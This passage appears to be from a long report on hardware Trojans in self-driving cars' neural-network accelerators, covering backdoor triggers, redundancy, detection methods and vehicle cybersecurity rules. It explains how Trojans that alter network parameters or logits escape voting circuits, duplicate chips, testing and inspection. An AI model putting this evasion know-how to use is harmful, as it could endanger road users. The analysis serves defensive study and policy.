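Crash figures have the same weakness. Suppose human drivers would have 200 serious crashes over the distance a fleet covers, and the fleet has ten, which is 95 per cent fewer. If a backdoor then causes four more, the total of 14 is still 93 per cent lower than for human drivers. The increase would not stand out statistically either. If crashes happen independently and ten is the normal average, chance alone produces 14 or more about one time in seven.

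Suppose the cars passed the trigger 1,000 times. Four crashes would then be one in every 250 passes. If a human driver has one serious crash in 100,000 passes through the same junctions, the cars are 400 times as dangerous there, although they are still far safer overall.

Waymo's cars received 12 citations for school-bus violations in seven weeks. At two million miles a week, they drove about 14 million miles in that time, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take a century to cover that distance. But most of those miles had no stopped school bus in them. A more useful rate would divide all violations, including those for which the police issued no citation, by the number of stopped buses the cars met. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published that number.

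A long driving record on one road can also be misleading. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash.

Engineers can find a rare fault by counting failures separately for each kind of scene. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus problem in October 2025 while analysing a rise in cars passing extended stop arms. They already knew that stop arms mattered, and they could compare the new software release with earlier ones. With a backdoor, they would not know which scenes to count, because only the attacker knows the trigger. A trigger such as a sticker on one sign might cause repeated failures at one junction, but a Trojan triggered by a frame counter would leave no such cluster. Its failures could also begin with no software update to suspect.

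### Repair by update and by replacement

Once engineers know the cause of a software fault, they can repair a whole fleet quickly. Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to release the school-bus fix outside its normal schedule, and the last car had it 18 days later. Waymo owns all the cars, so it did not have to contact owners or arrange workshop visits. It filed the recall more than three weeks after finishing the update.

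In 2021, Tesla had to recall about 135,000 older Model S and Model X cars to replace hardware. A memory chip in the computer behind the central touchscreen wore out after several years of use, and drivers could lose the picture from the reversing camera. Tesla had tried to limit the effects with software updates, but NHTSA considered them inadequate. Tesla then agreed to have a technician fit each car with a new circuit board that had a larger memory.

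| | Waymo, 2025 | Tesla, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars recalled | 3,067 | About 135,000 |
| Fault | The car drove on while a school bus was stopped | A memory chip wore out |
| Repair | Remote software update | New circuit board |
| Work on each car | None | Replacement by a technician |

Replacing a driving computer because of a Trojan could take much longer. Tesla could buy a larger memory chip, but a new copy of an accelerator with a Trojan in its design would contain the same Trojan. The chip company would have to find the malicious circuit, remove it from the design and manufacture clean chips before workshops could start replacing the computers.

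An update is faster but may not fix the fault, as the incidents at construction sites show. If the cause is in the chip, software engineers may also spend a long time looking for it in their own code.

### What software could do about a faulty chip

Waymo has used software to limit the danger from a fault it could not yet repair. In spring 2026, it found that its cars might slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads. While it worked on a permanent repair, it restricted driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps, according to NHTSA's recall notice. All the cars had these changes by 20 April. Keeping the cars off freeways in November was a similar measure.

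A carmaker could do something similar if it learned that its accelerators misread stop signs. It could program the planner to stop at every stop sign on the map, whatever the camera network reported, and allow automated driving only where the map was reliable. The car could also run sign recognition on another processor in the same computer, if one had spare capacity. Recognition would probably take longer there, so the car might have to drive more slowly to leave enough time for braking.

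The carmaker could also switch to a network with a different structure. This would disable the Vitis Trojan until the attacker loaded a new backdoor, but it would not stop a Trojan that counts frames and changes the logits directly. If that counter resets when the power goes off, the carmaker could have each car restart its computer while parked, before the count gets high enough to trigger the Trojan.

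These measures are only possible if engineers know roughly what the Trojan does. Otherwise the carmaker would have to switch off automated driving. Owners of private cars with driver assistance could still drive them, but a robotaxi service would have to stop until it replaced its cars' computers.

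## Safeguards: duplicate circuits, comparison tests and chip inspection

A carmaker unsure whether its accelerators contain a Trojan can add circuits that check the calculations while the car drives, or examine the chips before installing them. Almost all of these checks compare the accelerator with something the carmaker trusts, such as a design file, a program or a second copy of a circuit. The comparison won't reveal a Trojan if an attacker has altered both in the same way.

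### Triplicating the most vulnerable circuits

Duplicating a whole accelerator is expensive, so Sun, Halak and Kazmierski looked for the parts where a small Trojan does the most damage (*Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, 2025). They designed accelerators for three compact image networks and trained the networks on German traffic signs, using all 43 kinds in some tests and only speed limit signs in others. In simulations, they then put a Trojan into one processing unit at a time and measured how many pictures the network misclassified while the Trojan was active.

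| Unit with the Trojan | What the Trojan did | Misclassified pictures (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4–9 |
| Convolution | Made multiplications less precise | 4–14 |
| Fully connected | Made multiplications less precise | 5–9 |
| Pooling | Output the smallest of several neighbouring values instead of the largest | 8–35 |
| Activation | Let values leave their normal range of 0 to 6 | 68–91 |
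| Final classification | Chose the class with the lowest logit instead of the highest | 100 |

The rate is 100 per cent because the Trojan picks the class with the lowest logit, which is hardly ever the correct one. The low rates for convolution and fully connected units are weak evidence that these units are safe, because there the Trojan only made the arithmetic coarser, while in the other units it reversed or disabled the unit's function. The Vitis Trojan replaced 30 parameters of a fully connected layer and made the network misread 78 per cent of stop signs with the trigger, although the table ranks this kind of layer among the safest. The ranking therefore reflects the kind of Trojan as well as its location.

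Sun and colleagues tested two remedies. One, selective triplication, adds two extra copies of each vulnerable unit and uses the result that at least two of the three share. It increased the accelerator's area by 6 to 10 per cent. They give the increase for protecting every unit this way as 99 per cent, which seems low, since two extra copies of everything should add about 200 per cent.

The other remedy, rotating checks, adds three spare units of each type. In every clock cycle, two spares repeat the calculation of one working unit, and a voting circuit compares the three results. If the working unit's result differs, the controller replaces that unit with the third spare. Checking every unit once takes 52 to 148 clock cycles, depending on the network. At 100 million cycles a second, that is less than two millionths of a second, so the Trojan could spoil one frame at most. This remedy added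 only about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent to the area.

With a Trojan present, the networks misclassified 9 to 14 per cent of pictures under triplication and 5 to 14 per cent under rotating checks, compared with 4 to 9 per cent without a Trojan. Both remedies should completely neutralise a Trojan in the classification unit, but Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which units are protected and moves the Trojan elsewhere. The error rates match those for a Trojan in the most damaging unit left unprotected. Rotating checks did slightly better because they also cover some pooling units that triplication leaves out.

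Both results depend on the assumption that the attacker can insert only one Trojan, in one unit. An attacker who can alter two units can outvote the third, so the designers would need five copies of each unit instead of three. An attacker who alters the voting circuit defeats triplication, but rotating checks would still work.

Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker acts only in the later stages of chip-making, when a company combines the circuit blocks or manufactures the chip, which excludes a dishonest supplier of IP cores. This exclusion matters because engineers usually describe a processing unit once, and software then copies it wherever the design needs one. A Trojan in that description would be in all three copies, and they would all give the same wrong result.

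### Why a vote cannot correct altered parameters

Suppose each of three copies gives a wrong result with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote fails only if at least two are wrong, which has the probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If *p* is one in 1,000, the vote fails about three times in a million, so triplication works very well against faults inside the copies.

However, the copies receive their parameters from the same memory through the same circuit, where the Vitis Trojan replaces the parameters. In the simplified example of that attack, each of the three copies should calculate 0 × 20 = 0, but receives the altered parameter and calculates 0.5 × 20 = 10. The voting circuit receives three 10s and passes on 10. Adding a fourth or fifth copy would make no difference, because each would calculate correctly with the same altered parameter.

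The same problem arises at the network's output. HAMLOCK's circuit raises the target class's logit before the accelerator picks the class with the highest logit. Three classification units would all receive the raised logit and choose the same wrong sign.

Voting among duplicate circuits would help only if each copy fetched the parameters from memory by its own route, through a separately designed circuit. With three copies, that would triple the traffic between the memory and the accelerator, which designers try hard to keep low. Computing a hash of the parameters where they enter the multiplication units, after any circuit that could have replaced them, would add less traffic, but the carmaker would have to trust the circuit that computes the hash.

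### Two computers in one car

Some carmakers duplicate whole chips. In 2019 Tesla presented a car computer with two identical chips, each with its own memory and power supply. Tesla said the chips compared their driving plans before the car acted. Its current computer, AI4, also has two chips. NVIDIA's Pegasus, an earlier computer for self-driving cars, had two main chips and two separate graphics processors.

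Functional safety is one reason for such designs. ISO 26262 rates each hazard from A to D by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. For a D-rated hazard, the target is fewer than ten dangerous random hardware failures in a billion hours of operation. Engineers must also show that safety mechanisms cover nearly all the single faults that could cause such a failure.

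Two identical chips can detect random faults because such a fault is very unlikely to affect both in the same way at the same time. If radiation changes a bit in one chip, the two outputs differ, and the car can slow down and stop. The comparison does not show which chip is wrong, so a car that needs to keep driving requires a third chip or some other way to decide which output to use.

ISO 26262 treats design mistakes separately, as systematic faults. Every copy of a chip has the same design mistake, so an average failure rate means little. The standard instead requires careful reviews and tests during development, and an analysis of anything that could make duplicate parts fail together. A Trojan in the chip's design resembles a systematic fault because every copy has it, but the attacker meant it to pass those reviews and tests. When two duplicate chips with the Trojan receive the same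 picture of a stop sign with the trigger, both output "right of way", and the comparison finds no difference.

Two chips of the same design can still expose some Trojans. If the factory altered only certain batches, a car with one chip from an altered batch and one from a clean batch would get conflicting results. The same would happen if an attacker loaded the Vitis Trojan's parameters into only one of the chips.

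A frame counter normally reaches its limit in both chips at the same moment, because they start together and process the same frames. The carmaker could prevent this by running one chip for ten minutes before each trip. That chip would then begin to fail ten minutes before the other, and their outputs would differ as soon as an affected sign came into view. This needs no extra hardware, but it does not help against a backdoor triggered by a sticker.

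### What different designs would add and cost

Two chips of different design would be much harder to attack if they came from different companies that used different IP cores, design tools and factories. The attacker would have to tamper with both and make them give the same wrong label for the same trigger. If only one chip has a Trojan, the outputs differ when the Trojan activates. Both chips would still fail together if the network itself had a backdoor, or if the two companies had in fact bought the same altered IP core.

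A carmaker that used two different chip designs would have to convert the network for both, maintain two sets of software and repeat its safety tests on each chip after every update. It could also no longer treat every difference in output as a fault. Two identical chips running the same integer network should agree exactly, but different designs may quantise and round differently. If they gave different labels for one frame in 1,000, a car with one camera recording 30 frames per second would have an alarm about every 33 seconds. The software would have to tolerate brief differences and compare confirmed objects over several frames, which takes time that the car may need for braking.

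Having two manufacturers make the same design is a cheaper compromise. A Trojan added at one factory would not be in the other factory's chips, so a car with one chip from each could detect it. A Trojan in the design files would still be in both chips.

### Random faults and chosen faults

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) shows that a car's resistance to random faults is a poor guide to its resistance to deliberately chosen ones. The researchers built DriveFI, a program that puts faults into a driving system during simulated journeys, and used it on NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They were preparing for accidental faults, not attacks, five years before the Vitis Trojan.

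In 2,400 runs of the DriveAV driving software, researchers changed one or two random bits in the results of the graphics processor's calculations. They left out faults in stored data because they assumed error-correcting memory would deal with them. About 1.9 per cent of the faults changed the commands to the steering, accelerator or brakes. Another 7.35 per cent made the software crash or hang, and a backup system should be able to handle those failures. Very few faults caused the software to misclassify an object, in some cases for up to eight frames, and none of these errors affected the controls. None of the runs ended in a dangerous situation.

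Jha and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rest of the driving system. New sensor data soon replaced a wrong result, other sensors made up for a faulty sensor, and the car had enough room for a brief mistake at most moments of a drive.

They then used DriveFI to select the faults. For Apollo, it could cause 41 kinds of error, such as removing an obstacle or applying full throttle, in any of 2,400 frames of a journey, giving 98,400 possible faults. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days, so DriveFI used a statistical model of the car to predict which faults would leave the car too little room to stop or make it leave its lane. In less than four hours, it selected 561 faults from three journeys. When the researchers simulated these, 460 (82 per cent) caused a hazard, and nearly all the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. The abstract calls all 561 safety-critical, although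 101 caused no hazard in the simulation.

A single fault at a randomly chosen moment never caused a hazard on either system. Only 68 of 7,200 frames were dangerous, typically those in which the car first detected a pedestrian or began to brake. An attacker who uses a sticker can pick such a moment by choosing where to put it. Weeks of random tests without a hazard are therefore good evidence of safety against radiation and ageing, but not against a Trojan.

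The comparison is imperfect because DriveFI changed the driving software's outputs directly, often to an extreme value, which a real Trojan might not be able to do. DriveFI also targeted an object's label only after Apollo had combined data from several sensors, not the label from the camera alone. This suggests that a Trojan affecting only the camera network would do less harm in a car with other sensors.

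DriveAV coped better than Apollo when Jha and colleagues made obstacles disappear. The researchers attribute this partly to a separate network that detects only free road, so the car avoids an occupied space even if it has misclassified the object there. A second chip of a different design could also check for free road without repeating all the main accelerator's work. It could detect a pedestrian the main accelerator missed, but not a misread stop sign, because the road beyond the sign may be free.

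### What each detection method needs

The alternative to checking every calculation is to look for the Trojan itself. The methods differ mainly in what the carmaker has to trust.

| Method | What the carmaker has to trust |
|---|---|
| Comparing the chip's outputs with software | A sound copy of the converted network, an exact model of the chip's arithmetic and another processor to run them |
| Shuffling the parameters | The software that shuffles them, but no clean chip |
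| Checking the design | A correct specification, and design files that match the finished chip |
| Measuring power | Measurements from chips known to be clean |
| Imaging the chip | The original layout file |

A company that designs its own accelerator may have all of these, but a carmaker that buys a finished chip often has none of them. *HOACS* (2024), a study of off-the-shelf processors, lists cars among their uses and warns that buyers depend completely on outside companies for design and manufacture.

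### Comparing the chip with software

An engineer can run the same pictures through the accelerator and through a software copy of the network, then compare the results. Comparing logits is much better than comparing labels. The Vitis Trojan replaces parameters for every picture, so it slightly changes the logits of an ordinary stop sign even though the label is still "stop". Comparing logits can therefore reveal the Trojan even when the trigger is absent.

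A comparison test works only if the software reproduces the chip's integer arithmetic exactly, including the rounding. Otherwise the engineer cannot tell a Trojan from ordinary quantisation error.

The comparison also cannot detect a Trojan while it is still empty or inactive. Sun and colleagues mention FM-ModComp, a method that makes a Trojan more likely to activate during testing, but warn that such methods can fail if the Trojan activates only after a particular sequence of classification results.

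The carmaker could continue the comparison tests after selling the car. Suppose each car saves one frame in 1,000, chosen at random, together with the accelerator's logits, and a data centre later recalculates them. At 30 frames per second, a sticker that is readable for two seconds appears in 60 frames. A passing car has a 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6 per cent, chance of saving at least one of them. After 100 passes, the chance that at least one has been saved is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent. This would give investigators a picture of the trigger and proof that the chip had calculated wrongly, although it would not protect the first cars to pass the sticker.

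### Shuffling the parameters

A Trojan that replaces particular parameters has to find them first. The carmaker can make this harder by changing their order, because the order of the neurons within a layer does not affect the result. For two successive layers,

*W*₂ σ(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂*P*ᵀ) σ(*PW*₁*x*),

where *x* is the input, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the layers' parameters, σ is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, and *P* rearranges the neurons. *P*ᵀ reverses the rearrangement in the next layer. If neuron 17 moves to position 402, all its incoming and outgoing parameters move with it, and the logits stay the same apart from possible rounding differences.

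After shuffling, the pieces of the network contain the same numbers in a different order, so they should no longer match the Vitis Trojan's list, and the Trojan would do nothing. The attacker could not easily search for single values instead, because each of the 256 possible integer values occurs about 170 times on average among the 44,032 parameters in the network's last layer.

The software could shuffle the network's neurons into a new order each time the car starts, after checking the signature on the original file. An attacker who copied the network from one car would then not know the order in another. HAMLOCK's circuit would also no longer monitor the right neuron, unless the dishonest chip company supplied the shuffling software or could track where the neuron had moved.

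Shuffling does not stop a Trojan that changes the logits directly. To limit that attack, the software can also shuffle the order of the classes. If a circuit always raises the logit in position 14 and a sign network has 43 classes, "right of way" will be in that position only one time in 43. The car would still misread signs, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong label it gives them.

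All this follows from the arithmetic, and a carmaker would need to test real chips to know how well shuffling works. Some networks add the output of one layer to that of a later one, so both layers must use the same order. Shuffling at every start also takes time and adds a program that an attacker could target.

### Checking the design before manufacture

Engineers can look for a Trojan before the factory makes any chips, when they can still read the whole circuit description. One established method is to record which parts of the circuit normal tests never activate. These parts are suspicious because a Trojan has to stay inactive during testing. Sun and colleagues point out that this method does not help if the attacker has changed the specification, since the malicious circuit then counts as part of the intended design.

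Formal verification and simulation also need a specification. When Hasan and colleagues examined NVIDIA's open accelerator design, they used AI tools to list what needed protection, describe possible attacks and write the tests. They recommend such tools because they save time, but insist that engineers confirm the results by simulation or formal proof. The missing access check in their study was relatively easy to test for once they had thought of it. Detecting a hidden counter that activates after hours of use would require either an extremely long simulation or a proof that covers every state of the circuit.

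Another approach treats the circuit as a graph of connected components and trains a neural network to recognise the patterns that Trojans form in it. Training requires examples of clean and altered circuits, and most public examples are small and made by hand. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) created Trojan-like patterns in designs with up to millions of connections, closer to the size of real chips. The leading graph-based detectors they tried failed to find these patterns. Good results on small test circuits are therefore weak evidence that such detectors would work on a car chip.

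### Measuring power

A Trojan uses some power even when it is inactive. In *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026) trained a neural network to predict how much power a clean circuit uses from moment to moment. If the prediction is repeatedly wrong for another copy of the circuit, that copy may contain a Trojan. The method also requires a few measurements from circuits with known Trojans to decide how large an error is suspicious.

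The measurements came from an FPGA running an encryption circuit or a simple communication circuit, not an accelerator. The test of the method's limit used random noise, added to the clean measurements, as a stand-in for a Trojan. The method worked reliably when the noise was at least 3 per cent of peak power, but not below that.

Most of the Trojans designed for accelerators would probably fall below this limit, although HAMLOCK might exceed it in a very small accelerator. If every copy of the chip contains the Trojan, the carmaker also has no clean chip to measure.

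### Looking inside the chip

A laboratory can open a chip, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare them with the layout file the designer sent to the factory. A chip contains hundreds of thousands or millions of standard cells, which are small blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. An attacker at the factory could add cells in empty spaces or replace existing ones.

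*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such changes can be found. The team, which included researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, used four finished chips from Moos's doctoral research. Because the circuits could no longer be altered, Moos changed the design files instead, so that each chip differed from its files in ten places, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing where they were.

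| Chip generation | Standard cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. Added cells were easy to find because they have metal contacts where the layout shows only filler. A replaced cell can look very similar to the original, and the images of the 28 nm chip, which has the smallest features, were not clear enough to find three of the six replaced cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. The researchers expect better microscopes and software to improve the results, and the university says a clean room would also help.

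The method looks promising for Trojans that a factory adds to an accelerator. If the Vitis Trojan took up 0.24 per cent of the 28 nm chip, it would consist of about 3,500 cells, and inspectors would need to notice only a few of them. But Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of Trojans. A Trojan added during design would also be in the layout file, so comparing the chip with the file would not reveal it.

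The other difficulty is that car chips are large. Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to photograph less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, one microscope would take about 20 months to photograph a car chip of 400 square millimetres. The newest car chips also have much smaller structures than the 28 nm chip, so they need sharper pictures.

Opening a chip destroys it, so a carmaker can examine only a sample. Examining one chip is enough to find a Trojan that is in all of them. If the factory altered one chip in 100, examining ten would give less than a 10 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

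The Fraunhofer institute EMFT in Munich offers high-resolution analysis of chip layouts to companies that suspect a competitor of copying their designs, according to Fraunhofer's *Detecting Chip-Level IP Infringement* (2026). Von Rekowski (2026), in *Patentstreit*, reports that the researchers expose a chip layer by layer, reconstruct its circuits and also look for signs of manipulation. Reconstructing a circuit could in principle reveal a Trojan that is also in the layout file, but the analysts would have to work out what each part does and recognise that one of them has no legitimate purpose.

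### Whether anyone has found a Trojan in a commercial chip

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious Trojan in a commercial chip. The best-known suspected case is the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the American company Actel launched in 2005 and advertised as highly secure. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, described a hidden function in it, protected by a secret key. They extracted the key and found that anyone with it could switch off the chip's security, read its configuration, reprogram it or permanently damage it. They called this the first documented backdoor in a real-world chip.

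A draft became public by accident in May 2012, and some reports said that Chinese manufacturers had planted the backdoor. Skorobogatov denies in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that he ever claimed this. He wrote in an earlier letter to government bodies that the manufacturer had inserted it.

Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that the function was an internal test facility for factory use. eeNews Europe's *microsemi tackles fpga security worries* quotes the company as saying that the facility "is disabled in all shipped devices" and that nobody can enter it without the customer's passcode. According to Evertiq, the researchers answered that customers had to set a special fuse to get the full protection, and that the company did not tell them this. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had confirmed to him that the function was the factory test interface.

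Both sides therefore agree on where the function came from, but not on how dangerous it was. Actel built it on purpose, and there is no evidence that it did so to harm its customers or that an outsider added it. If the researchers were right about the key, the function was still a serious weakness, and Skorobogatov says that only a new chip design could remove it. Unlike the backdoors in the accelerator studies, which make a chip calculate wrongly under a chosen condition, this one gave access to the chip. However, an attacker could have used that access to reprogram the FPGA with a circuit that calculates wrongly in the same way.

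In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Even if true, the report describes an extra component on a board rather than a change inside a commercial chip.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security later commissioned a study of manipulation during manufacturing. The experts concluded that someone could impair a product's security or function at every step, according to the German science news service idw. It wrote that hardware Trojans "could become a threat". The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has built such a Trojan, because few buyers have the layout file for their chips and very few chips are ever examined with an electron microscope.

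## Rules on the security and origin of vehicle computers

None of the main rules on vehicle cybersecurity requires a carmaker to examine its accelerators for hidden circuits. A United Nations regulation, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, requires carmakers to show that they manage cybersecurity risks, including risks from suppliers. The United States bans certain parts because of who makes or supplies them. The ban covers a connected car's radio equipment and the software that drives a self-driving car, but not the chips that run its neural networks.

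### The US connected-vehicle rule

The US Commerce Department issued its rule in January 2025. In *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that Chinese and Russian law can compel companies to help the security services, so a supplier with access to a car's software or radio could be made to pass on data or take control of the car. One critic of the draft called these threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason to avoid a conflict. The Bureau conceded that many of the risks lie in the future, but replied that the strategic gain from an attack might outweigh the drawbacks.

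The rule applies to road vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) that can communicate by radio. The rule covers a supplier if China or Russia owns, controls or directs it, or has jurisdiction over it. This includes the Chinese subsidiary of an American company, but not a supplier elsewhere that merely employs Chinese citizens. The table follows the text in force in July 2026, from *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

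| Part of the car | Covered? | First model year |
|---|---|---|
| Communications hardware, such as modems and their control chips | Yes | 2030 |
| Communications software | Yes | 2027 |
| Automated-driving software | Yes | 2027 |
| Automated-driving hardware, including accelerators | No | – |
| Driver assistance that needs a supervising driver | No | – |

The ban on communications hardware that has no model year starts in January 2029. From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if no regulated part comes from China or Russia, and they may not run robotaxi services there.

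The software ban does not cover open-source software, but the Bureau applies this exception to a neural network only if its developers share all of the source code and training data. The ban also exempts code written before 17 March 2026, provided that no company linked to a foreign adversary has maintained or altered it since. The Bureau can also authorise a banned transaction, either for everyone in a certain situation or for one applicant.

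At least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year, importers and carmakers must declare that their regulated parts do not come from banned suppliers. They must research their supply chains and keep the evidence for ten years, but they may rely on statements from their suppliers. The draft rule would have required a list of components with every declaration. After companies objected that such lists contain trade secrets, the Bureau dropped this requirement and can instead ask to see documents. Neither version would have revealed a Trojan, because an IP core with a malicious circuit appears in a list of components under its ordinary name.

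### Why the rule leaves out accelerators

The rule defines an automated driving system as hardware and software together, but its bans apply only to the software. The Bureau says it deliberately left out the hardware because the hardware varies widely from one carmaker to another, it rarely has its own connection to the outside world, and regulating so many supply chains would do economic harm out of proportion to the gain in security. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, had called this exclusion "appropriate and appreciated" in its comments on the draft.

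The point about connections makes sense for data theft or remote control, but it is much weaker for a Trojan triggered by a sticker or a frame count, which needs no connection when it acts. The Bureau recognises that someone in the supply chain could hide a backdoor in hardware, but discusses this danger only for communications equipment.

Whether the rule bans an import can depend on a chip's purpose. In one of the Bureau's examples, an American company develops a mobile-radio chip with a chip designer based in China and builds it into a communications unit. The rule bans importing the unit. It would not ban the import if the companies had instead developed an accelerator that played no part in the car's communications.

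A single chip that runs both the driving network and the modem could fall under the ban, because the rule's list of communications hardware includes systems on a chip and FPGAs if they directly enable the radio link and are directly connected to it. Carmakers can ask the Bureau for an opinion on a particular case.

It is also not entirely clear how the software ban applies to the driving network. The ban covers software that runs on a system's "primary processing unit", which the Bureau describes as the central or graphics processor, but a driving network may run mostly on a separate accelerator. Another of the Bureau's examples treats object detection and classification software as covered, so a carmaker would be unwise to assume that a network on an accelerator is exempt.

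The software ban also exempts firmware. The Bureau says that firmware carries similar risks, but that suppliers usually ship it with the hardware, so banning it would amount to banning the hardware. An attacker who altered an accelerator's firmware to change parameters in memory, as in the Eclypsium demonstration, would be using a component that the rule does not restrict.

### Ford's request and a new bill

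The software ban has already affected the Lincoln Nautilus, a car with American software, according to *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times based on a Reuters report. Ford develops the car's software in the United States but installs it at a factory in China, and the rule treats a company that installs software as a supplier. Ford therefore asked for authorisation to import the 2027 model, probably from January. Reuters called the licensing process "complex and opaque". The Bureau does not publish its decisions on individual applications, so outsiders cannot see what evidence it accepts.

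On 2 December 2026, two senators and two House members, from both parties, announced that they had agreed on the Connected Vehicle Security Act. According to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026), the bill would restrict vehicles, software and hardware linked to China and other foreign adversaries from 1 January 2027, but Congress still has to pass it. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* describes the latest House text as covering "connectivity hardware" from 2030. If that description is complete, the law would still not cover accelerators.

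The bill's ownership rules have been more controversial. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) reported in July that the proposed limits could affect carmakers headquartered outside China. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the bill needed substantial changes, according to *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026).

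### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155 applies regardless of which country a part comes from. The European Union has required it for all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use it, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval before sale.

A carmaker needs two approvals. First, an authority checks the company's system for managing cybersecurity during development, production and use, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The carmaker then applies for approval of each vehicle type. It must identify the risks to that vehicle, including those from suppliers, show how it has addressed them, and test whether its measures work. The authority reviews the documents and tests a sample vehicle.

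The regulation's list of threats includes hardware designed to enable an attack, so a Trojan is within its scope. The listed countermeasure is to follow good cybersecurity practice when developing hardware and software. The regulation does not require the carmaker to obtain the chip's layout, open a chip or compare the chip's logits with those of a software copy. A tester who tries to break into the sample car might find a debugging port left open by mistake, but would have almost no chance of finding a circuit triggered by a sticker the tester doesn't know about.

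The regulation could still hinder some of the attacks. For example, a carmaker that protects its update servers and signing keys makes it harder to load a backdoor into the Vitis Trojan. The regulation also requires carmakers to monitor their vehicles for attacks after sale, which gives them a reason to investigate a series of misread signs.

### What ISO/SAE 21434 requires

Many carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard published in 2021, to meet the UN regulation. The standard requires a company that buys a component to assess whether the supplier can develop products securely, and the two must agree in writing who is responsible for what. For a chip, the evidence usually consists of the supplier's risk analysis, test reports and descriptions of its development process. When NVIDIA cites the standard for Thor, it is mainly describing how it developed the chip. The citation does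 not mean that an independent laboratory has compared the finished circuit with the design.

The standard's method for ranking risks may also lead a carmaker to give Trojans little attention. Engineers estimate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is. An annex offers a points system for feasibility, in which more points mean a more difficult attack. An attack that takes more than six months to prepare gets 19 points for time, and one that needs several kinds of expert gets 8 for expertise. That makes

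19 + 8 = 27,

before counting any points for inside knowledge, access or equipment. From 25 points upwards, feasibility is "very low", the bottom category. This reduces the overall risk rating even if the harm would be severe, and the carmaker may decide to accept the risk.

The points measure the effort for the whole attack, not the effort per car. That is reasonable for a thief who wants to break into one car, but an attacker who puts a Trojan into a chip's design does the difficult work once, and the Trojan is then in every copy of the chip, perhaps in millions of cars.

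Companies asked the US Bureau to exempt software from the ban if it had undergone a risk analysis under ISO/SAE 21434. The Bureau refused to accept the standard as sufficient on its own, but it considers conformity with the standard and the UN regulation when a company applies for an individual authorisation. It may also add conditions such as outside audits, regular reports and controls on how the company is run.

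In December 2024, ISO also published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to its public description, it covers dangerous behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors and the limits of the AI itself. Like ISO 26262, it is about safety from faults, and the description does not mention deliberate changes to a chip.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

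China has also raised suspicions about American chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The H20 is used in data centres, not cars. The alleged backdoors would have let someone locate the chip or shut it down remotely, which is different from how the backdoors in the accelerator studies work.

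The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American experts considered NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they also had no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building such things into chips would help hackers.

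Neither side could settle the matter in public. A Chinese laboratory that opened an H20 would have had to work out the purpose of billions of transistors without the original layout. Handing over the layout would have meant NVIDIA giving its most valuable designs to a foreign government, and the inspectors would still have had to decide whether every function in it was legitimate. In the earlier dispute over the ProASIC3, researchers had at least published a specific function that the manufacturer could confirm and explain.

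### Restricting suppliers or checking products

The best argument for restricting suppliers is that a buyer who avoids a supplier avoids that supplier's Trojans, including those nobody knows how to detect. A company's owners and headquarters are also much easier to check than its circuits.

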